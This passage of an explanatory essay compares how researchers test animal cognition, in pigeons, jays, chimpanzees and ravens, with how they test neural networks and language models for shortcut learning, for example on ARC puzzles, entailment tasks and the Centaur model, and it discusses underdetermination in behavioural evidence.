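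The evidence for value transfer is also consistent with pigeons trying to put the items in order. Von Fersen and colleagues closed the series into a loop by adding an item that beat A, the first item, and lost to the last. Pigeons no longer made the inference, as value transfer predicts, because no item now had a better-placed partner than the rest. But a loop has no consistent order, so pigeons that were trying to order the items should have failed too.

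Camarena and colleagues made the rewards unreliable. In one experiment they rewarded the correct choice in every pair 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, and in the other they used 70% and 30%. They reasoned that an animal relying on reward history should still choose B over D, because the items kept their order of value. Seven pigeons chose B over D 54% of the time in the first experiment, and five pigeons did so 64% of the time in the second. Neither figure was reliably above chance.

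However, most of these birds never learned one of the pairs they needed. In the first experiment, five of the seven pigeons failed to learn C over D, and by the end of that stage they were choosing D about 94% of the time. They had just learned that C loses to B, and may have kept avoiding C. A bird that has learned B over C, D over C and D over E has no information about whether B beats D, so these failures are not evidence for or against an ability to order the items.

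The extra trials with D and E are better evidence, and they count strongly against value transfer as calculated here, but they do not exclude every associative account. Camarena and colleagues note that, according to a recent review, associative models remain possible explanations, as do mechanisms that rely on the items' positions. But an associative model now has to explain why a light that has earned far more food than another is still chosen less often.

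### Birds that hide food

Jays hide food and retrieve it hours or months later. In laboratory experiments, they search according to what they hid, where and how long ago, and they change where they hide food to suit what will happen when they retrieve it. Some researchers conclude that jays imagine future events by reliving past ones, which is called *mental time travel*. Others think that the outcome of retrieving food simply changes how likely the bird is to hide that food in that place again.

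Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, turned both ideas into computer models and used them to simulate 28 published experiments. In one experiment, eight jays could hide worms in tray A but not in tray B, which was covered. The next day they could search both trays. For four of the birds, the experimenter had secretly moved the worms from A to B. After two such rounds, both trays were open for hiding, and these four mostly used B, while the others still preferred A.

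Both models have a separate hunger level for each food and a memory of what the bird hid, where and when. They differ in how a disappointing search affects the next decision about where to hide food.

In the associative model, looking at tray A brings back the memory of the worm. This reactivates the connection between worms and tray A that led the bird to hide one there. When the bird finds the tray empty, a signal weakens this connection. The next time the bird has a worm, it is less inclined to hide it in tray A, without needing to recall why.

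In the replay model, the bird keeps a list of past events. Before hiding a worm, it searches the list for earlier occasions that resemble the present one. It then replays the events that followed, up to the moment of retrieval. If the tray was empty at that point, the bird is less likely to use it now.

The associative model did at least as well as the replay model overall. Brea and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time to see which it needed. Without changeable connections for hiding food, the model did worse on the 11 experiments about planning. Without the memory as well, it also failed on the 11 experiments about what, where and when. It needed the hunger levels for the five experiments in which birds had eaten their fill of one food. Simpler versions went through the same procedure and failed, so the full model's success was not guaranteed.

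In simulations with as many birds as the original experiments, the associative model reproduced the statistical significance of the main results only about half the time. With ten times as many birds, it did so 85–90% of the time. Experiments of the original size would therefore often fail to detect planning-like behaviour in real jays that worked exactly like the model. Brea and colleagues suggest that this may explain why a recent attempt to repeat one of the planning experiments with six Canada jays failed.

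Voudouris notes that the associative model is the simpler of the two on most definitions of simplicity. But it still tracks several kinds of hunger and the age and contents of each hiding place, which is much more than most people mean when they say an animal merely associates.

### What a successful simulation proves

One model that reproduces a behaviour without a rule or a plan is enough to disprove the claim that the behaviour requires one. Brea and colleagues' associative model disproves the claim that only mental time travel could explain the 28 experiments. The model does not show that jays lack mental time travel, because the replay model explains the same results.

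A model is also known to be sufficient only for the tasks it has been tested on. Watanabe and Tsuji point out that the review behind the trace model included the first budgerigar test by Spierings and ten Cate, but not the later one with completely new sounds. New sounds leave traces like any others, but the birds had never learned to connect those traces with food. Feedback during the test could have made up for this, but checking would require running the model through the same trials with the same rewards.

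A good fit is weaker evidence for a model with adjustable numbers. The trace model has up to three rates, plus two numbers that convert its scores into responses, and Ghirlanda and colleagues fitted these separately for each experiment. An experiment with AB, BA, AA and BB yields only four scores, so a close match may mean little. Identifying results the model could not have matched is more informative. Whatever the rates, the model cannot make AB harder to tell from AA than from BB, so it would have failed if dogs and pigeons had shown that pattern. But the rates do affect how hard BA is to tell from AB. If traces lost only 30% of their strength while the other sound played, instead of half, BA would become harder to tell from AB than BB is, so the model could have accommodated either result.

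The food-hiding models have about twenty kinds of parameter, from the time a bird takes to digest to the speed at which it learns from an empty tray. Each of the 28 experiments supplies 56 measurements on average. Brea and colleagues fitted the parameters separately to each experiment, and when they required one set of values to cover all 28, none of the models captured the differences between experiments. They suspect seasonal effects or other unrecorded influences, which may be right, since jays hide more food at some times of year. But until a model fitted to some experiments can predict the others, its success on all of them is partly due to the fitting.

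When only one explanation has been modelled, the comparison is biased towards it. Watanabe and Tsuji object that Ghirlanda and colleagues never compared the trace model's fit with that of an explicit rule-based model for the same species. Ghirlanda and colleagues included a model of memory for order only as an illustration, and it never forgot anything. A real animal that used the rule "the first and last sounds are the same" would sometimes make mistakes, and it would have more trouble with longer strings because it would have to remember the first sound for longer. Unless a rule-based model includes these limits, every mistake counts against the rule, while the trace model gets credit for predicting mistakes even though researchers chose its rates to fit them.

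Brea and colleagues avoided this by also modelling the richer hypothesis, mental time travel. To do so, they had to specify details that discussions of mental time travel had left open: what the bird records, how it finds the relevant occasion and how it combines several memories into one choice. Other versions of mental time travel would fill in these details differently, so the finding that the associative model does equally well applies only to this version. Because both models are explicit, they could look for an experiment for which the models make different predictions. They found one, and their simulations suggest that a moderate number of birds would be enough to tell the models apart.

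## Testing neural networks by changing the problem

Researchers build models of jays and pigeons to find out what the birds might have learned. A neural network is already a computer program, so they can retrain, copy and test it as often as they like. But they face the same difficulty Pfungst faced with Hans, because a network may have learned a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on the usual data and fails when an incidental feature changes.

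### How training produces a shortcut

Training corrects a network most when it is wrong. When a network sorts examples into two categories, the correction from each example is usually proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right category. An untrained network assigns about 0.5 to each category. Suppose a simple cue, such as the background of a picture, points to the right category in 98 of every 100 training examples, and the network learns this cue first. If it then assigns 0.99 to the right category in those 98 examples, 1 − p falls from about 0.5 to 0.01 for each of them. Only the other two examples still push the network strongly towards the intended rule, and it can memorise those two instead of learning the rule.

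Now suppose the programmer tests the network on 1,000 new examples from the same source. The cue will be right for about 980 of them. A network that had learned the intended rule but made occasional mistakes might get the same score. The programmer could tell the two networks apart using the 20 or so examples in which the cue is wrong, but would have to know what the cue is to pick them out. If the cue is never wrong in that source, as with the stars and moons, there are no such examples.

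### A photo archive's tag and shared words

The program that recognised horses by a copyright tag is one such case. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) analysed it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard collection of photographs carried the tag of a horse-photo archive. The program, an older type than neural networks, recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. Lapuschkin and colleagues traced which parts of each picture contributed most to the program's answer. When they removed the tag from a picture, the program no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. Most of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag explains only part of the program's success. In some of the untagged pictures, the program relied on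 hurdles and other surroundings.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes a shortcut found in language models. The models had to judge whether one sentence *entails* another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The training set had about 393,000 pairs of sentences. In 2,419 of them, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, and in 2,158 of these the answer was yes. A model could therefore get about 89% of these pairs right by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second.

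McCoy and colleagues then wrote sentence pairs in which shared words mislead. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "the doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on the standard test. On the new pairs with complete overlap, it was nearly always right when the answer was yes, but right less than a fifth of the time when the answer was no. As with the bees that chose two shapes over three, a score this far below chance is evidence that the system was following the cue.

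In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT 100 times on the same data, varying only the random elements of training. All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On new pairs that swapped subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Networks with almost the same score on the standard test had learned quite different things.

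Later models did better on such sentences. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that models with more extensive pretraining could generalise from the few counterexamples in the training set, such as the 261 pairs in which complete overlap gave the wrong answer. The test is weaker evidence about current models, because the sentences have been public since 2019.

### Changing the numbers, the wording or the alphabet

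Today's language models learn from so much text that nobody can list the cues in it. Researchers therefore use *perturbation tests*, in which they change a problem in a way that should not affect a system that follows the rule.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into templates and varied the names and numbers (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024). The models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Their performance fell much further, by up to 65%, when the problem also included an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five. A pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might do the same, so we need to compare the models with humans before concluding much about reasoning from such a test.

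*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, taken from earlier work by McCoy's group. When GPT-4 was asked how many letters were in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29. A counting procedure should work equally well for both, but 30 is more common in ordinary text, and models of this kind learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The result shows that frequency influenced the answers, but it does not rule out that GPT-4 had some way to count. The model may have combined a rough count with a bias towards the more common number.

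Other tests change a convention, such as the order of the alphabet. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of a letter-string puzzle: if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on several sets of analogies, including puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle with an invented alphabet, which either reordered some letters or used symbols instead. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse.

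### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A wrong answer to an altered problem shows that something was wrong with the system's method, but not what that method was. Researchers can also ask a language model how it reached its answer, which they can't do with a bee.

Beger, Mitchell and others did this with puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set, with 480 test grids for 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people solved 91% of the test grids and GPT-4 solved 25%.

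*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the puzzles either as images or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour, and had to return the finished grid and the rule. In some conditions they could write and run Python code. The human answers came from the 2023 study, whose participants saw images and solved 73% of the puzzles on their first attempt.

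In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear, and a participant described the rule that way. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits every demonstration, but only because of the sizes and digits that happened to occur in them. Beger and colleagues called such rules "correct-unintended". They called rules that capture the concept "correct-intended", and rules that do not fit the demonstrations incorrect.

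For a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule would have given the right answer on all the puzzle's test grids. A pile with a solid, compact shape at the bottom would be a cue-conflict test for the rule.

When the models worked with text and could use Python, 73% of o3's correct grids came with the intended rule, 21% with an unintended one and 6% with an incorrect one. Gemini's figures were almost the same, and Claude's were 80%, 10% and 9%. For people they were 91%, 4% and 5%, excluding the 19% of answers whose rules the researchers could not classify. The size of the difference between people and models is uncertain because of this exclusion. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human share of such rules would be 26%, against 27% for o3.

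The next table uses the published breakdown to compare how often each model's grid was correct with how often its stated rule was the intended one, whether or not the grid was correct. All figures are percentages of the 480 test grids. The models could use Python.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 | 57 | 29 | 40 |
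| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 57 | 7 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 46 | 6 | 24 |

When the problems were presented as text, o3 scored 21 points higher than Claude on producing the right grid, but it was no better at stating the intended rule. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

A model could find an answer in one way and describe it in another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule that came with it, and over 90% did. This makes the rules useful evidence but does not prove that the models used them to produce the grids. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall proportions of rules in each class were stable. The percentages therefore describe a model's general tendencies, not a fixed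 method for each puzzle.

Another weakness of the comparison with people is that they saw colours, while the models saw digits, which invite rules about numbers. Nobody has tested whether people who saw only digits would find the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning whether a high score on the text version shows human-like abstraction. Their results do undermine that inference, whatever people would do with digits.

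If a model relies on the digits that stand for colours in ARC puzzles, replacing them should lower its score. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original puzzles with symbols such as & and % in place of digits. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79% to 65%, and on ARC's harder successor it fell from 23% to 15%. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits when it was trained on such puzzles. But the model may also split rows of symbols into awkward chunks, which would make the grids harder to read even for a system that used the intended rule. Keeping the digits but changing which colour each one stands for would help distinguish these explanations.

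### When the ability is there but the answer is wrong

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what a subject does on a test, from *competence*, the ability the test is supposed to measure. A shortcut raises performance above what the subject's competence would produce, but a subject can also have an ability that the test doesn't reveal.

When given the ConceptARC puzzles as text, without Python, Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2% of the grids right. The official ARC scoring method, used here, counts a grid as wrong if it is not in the requested format. When Beger and colleagues also accepted correct grids with formatting differences, such as extra brackets or commas between the rows, Claude's score rose to 72.5%, level with people's, while o3's stayed at 77.1%. Answer format therefore accounted for about 12 of the original 17 points between the two models.

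Images caused a different problem because the models often misjudged the size of the grid. A model that removed the correct object but drew eleven columns instead of twelve got no credit. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right. With Python, which the models used to analyse the images, its score rose to 29%, but perceptual errors still affected about half of its answers and about three quarters of Gemini's.

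In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call the failure to notice such obstacles "auxiliary oversight". They also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", refusing to count a strategy as competent because people do not use it. Some of the unintended rules in the ConceptARC study raise this problem. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini treated an empty cell as outside if a path of empty cells connected it to the edge of the grid. This is a good general definition of "outside", even if few people would put it that way. The rest of Gemini's rule was less general, since it would strip only the outer layer from a thick shape. Claude's rule about the pile of shapes, by contrast, fails when the bottom shape is compact. A perturbation test correctly distinguishes the two rules, but classifying them by what the puzzle's designer intended does not.

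### What newer models do

Models from early 2026 solve most of the public ARC puzzles. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five models on 400 of them, mostly at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 84–89% of the grids correctly. The models then had to use each rule in five other ways: write a program that carries it out, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and find a grid that the rule would turn into a given result. Depending on the model, they passed all five tests on 21–58% of the puzzles. Gemini and Claude had similar scores on the original task, but Gemini's rate of passing all five tests was about 21 percentage points higher. On 50 new, unpublished puzzles, every model's rate was between 1% and 8%.

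These rates are low partly because a model has to pass all five tests. A model that passes each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 33% of the time. The real models did better than this kind of calculation predicts, because a model that passed one test on a puzzle was more likely to pass the others. They were also inconsistent between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles in both.

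To see how much the variety of tests mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for a single kind of test repeated five times. Most of the failures therefore reflect an unreliability that repetition would also have revealed. For each new puzzle, at least one of two or three colleagues had produced the right grid, but nobody gave people the five further tests, so it is unclear how they would do on them.

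Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test on the same public puzzle, the program conflicted with the failed answer 79% of the time. But a correct program will conflict with a wrong answer almost by definition. Each test also took place in a separate conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program. It is more informative to compare how often a model fails another test after writing a correct program with how often it fails to write the program again.

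Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, measured how consistently models solve different test grids from the same puzzle. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the ConceptARC concepts, each with ten test grids instead of three, and tested eight open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

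If the model had an independent 63% chance of solving each test grid, it would solve all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. If it either had the rule or lacked it, and always applied the rule correctly, it would solve all ten in 63%. The actual figure lies in between, which could mean that the model often had a rule that worked for only some grids, or that it had the right rule but made mistakes in applying it. A model that errs on just 7% of grids would get all ten right about half the time. The pattern of errors would help distinguish these explanations, because a shortcut should fail on grids that lack the cue, while mistakes in applying the right rule should occur mostly on large or complicated grids, whether or not the cue is present.

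### Networks and animals as subjects

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that people who test language models should adopt five principles from research on animals. The principles are to design controls with the aim of refuting one's own hypothesis, vary the stimuli, study the kinds of mistake the subject makes, separate claims about behaviour from claims about mechanism, and make sure the subject can do what the test requires.

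*Position* illustrates the need for controls with the example of chimpanzees that had to pick the picture matching one they had just seen. They were right over 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate associations rather than a general rule of matching. To distinguish behaviour from mechanism, Rane and colleagues suggest the word "functional", which biologists already use. Adult meerkats "functionally" teach their young by bringing them injured prey, whether or not the adults understand what the young know. Likewise, a model that passes tests about other people's beliefs would have a "functional theory of mind" until there is evidence about how it passes them.

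Rane and colleagues also recommend Morgan's canon, in its usual reading as a principle of parsimony, but none of the five principles depends on it. They consider the objection that language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, differ too much from any animal for these methods to help. They answer that the methods already work for species that are very different from one another. This seems right, at least for control experiments, which require explanations that predict different results, whether or not the subject resembles an animal.

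Networks are in some ways easier to test than animals. Mondorf and colleagues could test each of their models on 16,000 grids three times. A language model can also start each problem from the same state, so it learns nothing from the previous one, whereas the budgerigars that earned food during their transfer test may have been learning during it.

Researchers can also control all of a network's training. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, more than any of the large models, which were given only three. Because nothing else changed, the extra examples must have caused the improvement. Such a conclusion is much harder to draw about an animal, because it also has experiences outside the experiment.

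*Test contamination*, a problem that did not arise with Hans, occurs when a model's training data contain items from the test. According to published reports, OpenAI trained o3 on public ARC puzzles and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the exact items are missing, a model may piece together an answer from similar ones. In her essay, Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. Outsiders can rarely check, because most companies keep their training data secret.

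New puzzles avoid contamination, but they may differ in difficulty from the originals. The eight models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new puzzles. The gap could be due to contamination or to the new puzzles being harder. Those about counting, for example, often require the model to draw the count as stripes over the existing grid, while the originals mostly used separate bars. Testing people on both sets would show how much harder the new puzzles are. So would testing a model whose training ended before the original set came out, since neither set could have been in its training data.

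### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

A dispute about a model called Centaur concerns a different kind of test, in which an answer is correct if it matches what people did. Binz, Schulz and colleagues further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than ten million choices people had made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of participants whose data were not used in training, including in some experiments that differed from the training set. The researchers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

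*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that such training should be expected to produce a good match, because it rewards agreement with human choices however the model achieves it. The paper tests this on a task in which a first choice affects which options come next. Some other language models, given only a description of the task and no special training on human choices in it, matched people about as well as Centaur. A match this good cannot show that Centaur works as people do, unless all these models happen to work that way.

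A poor match between a model and people can be more informative than a good one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, compared 50 language models with people in 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident. In the experiments that used text, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the answers from one half of the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. If the model and the people faced the same task, a gap this large means they must differ in how they arrive at answers. Wu and colleagues took care to keep the task the same, because earlier studies had often turned experiments into prompts without checking that the instructions and response options still matched.

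Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) ran a perturbation test on Centaur, replacing the description of a task with an instruction to give one particular answer whatever the rest of the text contained. A participant who understood this instruction would have obeyed it, but Centaur often went on predicting the choices that people had made under the original instructions. It may have relied on regularities in those choices, such as people's habit of repeating an option that has just been rewarded. A model can use such habits to predict people's choices quite well without using the description of the task.

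## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Until researchers changed the instructions, two explanations fitted Centaur's success, a situation called *underdetermination*. A further test often resolves it. But some rival explanations predict the same response to every possible stimulus, so more responses of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

### Tables, quus and finite machines

Any finite record of behaviour fits indefinitely many rules, as well as a lookup table that lists each stimulus with its response. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in 1982. If you have only ever added numbers below 57, your answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. You could be tested on 68 + 57, for which addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. But if you answer 125, your answers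 still fit a version of quus that departs from addition at some higher number.

Kripke asked a harder question, namely what makes it true that you meant addition all along. Finding an instruction in your head might not answer it, because someone could interpret the instruction in a quus-like way too. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) sets such problems aside on the grounds that they threaten all of cognitive science rather than one explanation in particular.

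In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that converses using a lookup table. Its programmers have stored every sensible typed conversation lasting up to an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, however clever its replies, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

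Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block thought this did not affect his argument, which was about what intelligence is. But it matters for explaining how an actual animal works, because the animal cannot be using such a table.

In 1956 Edward Moore considered machines with a fixed number of internal states. The experimenter gives the machine one input at a time and sees only its outputs. Each input moves the machine to a new state, which determines the output. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but behave differently in another.

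A box has one button and a lamp that shows green or red after each press. If the lamp has shown green a hundred times in a row, the box may have a single state and always show green, or it may have 101 states, count the presses and show red next time. But if the box is known to have at most five states, five green presses are enough to establish that the lamp will always show green. By then the box has either been in all five states, none of which shows red, or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same green loop for ever.

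Moore showed that a bound on the number of states also helps with more complicated machines. If two machines have at most n states each and start in known states, a test of at most 2n − 1 steps can tell them apart, provided they can be told apart at all. If the experimenter also knows that a machine can reach any state from any other and that no two of its states are equivalent, one sufficiently long experiment can identify it among all such machines with n states.

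This guarantee is of little practical use. There are about 10²³ ways to wire a machine with just ten states, two inputs and two outputs, and a brain has vastly more states. Researchers therefore rely on rougher assumptions about memory, and their conclusions depend heavily on these assumptions, which they can sometimes check. In 2006 Joël Fagot and Robert Cook found that pigeons could memorise the correct responses to roughly 800 to 1,200 pictures before reaching their limit. Forty pictures form 1,600 ordered pairs, so a pigeon that does well on all of them is probably not remembering each pair separately, provided that pairs are at least as hard to memorise as pictures.

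Kripke's function "quus" gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Limited memory does not rule out that a person is computing quus, because it takes hardly more memory than addition. We dismiss quus because nothing in a person's education or brain seems to make 57 special. That is a safe assumption about people, but a similar assumption about which numbers GPT-4 treats differently would have been wrong, because it counted 30 letters far more reliably than 29.

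Moore also described a four-state machine in which some experiment can distinguish any given pair of states, but no single experiment can always identify the starting state. The machine has two possible inputs, and each sends two different starting states to the same next state. After that, the machine's behaviour cannot reveal which of the two it started in. An experimenter with identical copies could solve this problem by giving each copy a different first input, which is possible with language models but not with crows.

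Comparing a short list of models also limits the alternatives. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Playing the employee, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, but players can earn the same amount with different strategies. The researchers therefore fitted four models to each player's choices over 150 rounds. The first learned only from its own payoffs, the second tracked the employer's past choices, the third also anticipated how its own choices would influence the employer, and the fourth did not learn. The third model fitted the human choices best. This method can find the best of the four models, but the real strategy may not be among them.

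### Do chimpanzees understand seeing?

Psychologists' longest-running argument about underdetermination is over studies of whether chimpanzees understand that others can see. In what *Vicarious representation* calls the key experiment, a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for two pieces of food. Both animals can see one piece, but only the subordinate can see the other, which it strongly prefers. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Josep Call and Michael Tomasello's 2008 conclusion from the evidence as a whole that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, but probably do not understand that others can have false beliefs.

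Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues objected that the subordinate needs no idea of seeing, an objection known as the *logical problem*. A chimpanzee can't directly perceive another animal's seeing, so it would have to infer it from cues such as open eyes, the direction of the head and a clear line from the eyes to the food. If these cues predict that the dominant will take the food, the chimpanzee can rely on them without inferring seeing, using the rule "avoid food that has a clear line to a dominant's eyes". A different rule of this kind could explain the results of an experiment with different cues.

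In 1998 Heyes proposed a test to get round this problem. Later authors refined it and called it the *goggles test*. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not through the other, which has red rims. It then meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and can beg from either. The chimpanzee has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it cannot have learned that people with red rims ignore begging. It knows only that it could not see through the red-rimmed pair itself. If it begs from the person who can see, it must have applied its own experience to someone else.

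Povinelli's group tried a version with visored buckets and got a negative result. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) began with a gaze-following task for 25 chimpanzees. An experimenter held up a mask that the animals had experienced as either opaque or see-through, then turned to face a toy. The chimpanzees looked towards the toy in about 60% of trials with each type of mask.

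The same researchers then let 18 chimpanzees steal food from a human competitor, who pulled it away if she saw a hand in the box. One of two boxes had an opaque lid. The other had a fly-screen lid that the chimpanzees could see through when it was raised. Once shut, it looked opaque to them, but the competitor could still see through it. The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56% of the time, slightly but significantly more often than chance. They chose it no more often in the second session than in the first, which counts against the idea that they had simply learned which box let them get the food.

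Each chimpanzee had 24 such trials, so 56% is only about one and a half choices more than guessing would produce. Ten of the 18 chose the opaque box more than half the time, when seven or eight would be expected to by chance. In the control trials, when the competitor had left the room, the chimpanzees had no preference, but the other lid in those trials was plainly transparent. Nobody checked whether they would have avoided the fly screen even without a competitor.

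In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues showed a film to 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Beforehand, 23 had learned that a cloth barrier was opaque, while the other 24 had been able to see through a barrier that looked the same from a distance. In the film, a man saw an object go into one of two boxes and then went behind the barrier. An ape-like character moved the object to the other box and finally took it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box, where he would expect the object to be. The others looked at both boxes about equally, as they should if they thought he had seen the object being taken away.

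The groups differed significantly in total looking time (p = 0.033), but this result comes from only 30 apes, because the other 17 looked at neither box at the crucial moment. The groups' first looks did not differ. Correcting for two measures would raise p to about 0.07, although researchers had already judged total looking time to be the more consistent measure. Results from the apes that knew the barrier as opaque also replicated a finding from an earlier film without the goggles element, even when Kano and colleagues excluded apes that had seen the matching version of that film. Attempts to replicate this version of the task with human infants and adults have generally failed, so the task is not very reliable.

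*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) reports negative results from two tasks that tested 92 pet dogs. The failure in the gaze-following task is informative because the task included a memory check. The dogs had looked through two tunnels, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. When they then heard the experimenter chopping food out of sight, 23 of the 32 dogs went first to the tunnel through which they could watch her, so as a group they remembered which screen was transparent. But they were no more likely to follow her gaze when she looked through that screen than when she faced the opaque one.

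A similar experiment with ravens had a clearer result. In Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, the birds first learned to spy through a peephole on a person hiding food in the next room. Later, nine ravens hid food while a loudspeaker in that room played raven sounds. When a peephole was open, they finished hiding food faster and returned less often to improve the hiding places than when the peephole and window were both shut. They behaved much as they did when another raven could watch them through the window. The ravens could not see another raven during the peephole test, so gaze cannot have been the cue.

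The birds heard recordings only in the trials with an open peephole. When everything was shut, they heard live ravens. Bugnyar and colleagues argue that if the recordings had seemed strange to the birds, they would have become cautious in general, which they did not. Playing the recording with both peepholes shut would have been a more direct check.

Critics such as Gergely Csibra and Robert Lurz have argued that an animal could pass the goggles test while treating seeing as a physical relation between eyes and objects, with no concept of a mind that perceives them. A chimpanzee might learn from its own experience that fly screen does not block a line of sight, and then apply its old rule about lines of sight to the competitor.

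The critics have had to give up their original rule, though, because it used cues that the chimpanzee could perceive in the other's behaviour or surroundings, and in the goggles test these are the same whether or not the other can see. The revised rule depends on a hidden property of the barrier that the chimpanzee knows only from looking through it. Kano and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors, where somebody can see you without facing you. A critic can reply that the chimpanzees use lines of sight that bend at mirrors, but the more such amendments the rule needs, the more it resembles an understanding of what others can see.

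### The same standard for people

The logical problem applies to people too, since they also judge what others can see from those others' eyes and heads and from whatever is in the way. Speech does not remove the problem, because saying "She can't see us" is also behaviour, and someone could have learned to say it whenever there is a wall in between. If the objection were enough to show that chimpanzees do not understand seeing, it would also show that people do not.

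This reply refutes the claim that no behaviour could count as evidence of understanding, but it does not show that chimpanzees understand seeing. We each know from our own case that a human being can understand seeing, and other people have brains and upbringings much like ours. A sceptic can accept this as evidence that other people understand seeing, and reasonably say that it is weaker evidence for chimpanzees and much weaker for ravens.

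The demand for equal treatment is more useful against particular objections. For example, the ravens were hand-reared, so someone might object that they passed only because living with humans had given them special abilities. Bugnyar and colleagues answer that children also grow up depending on humans for food, and nobody dismisses their understanding for that reason. Similarly, 18-month-old infants passed a version of the goggles test that used blindfolds. Anyone who counts this as evidence that infants understand seeing should count an equally strong result from apes as evidence that apes do too.

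### One hidden variable or sixteen rules

Andrew Whiten proposed a different answer to the logical problem. Many cues might affect an animal in the same way because they all change one internal state, which controls many responses. Whiten called such a state an *intervening variable*. Psychologists could have better evidence for it than for a growing list of separate rules.

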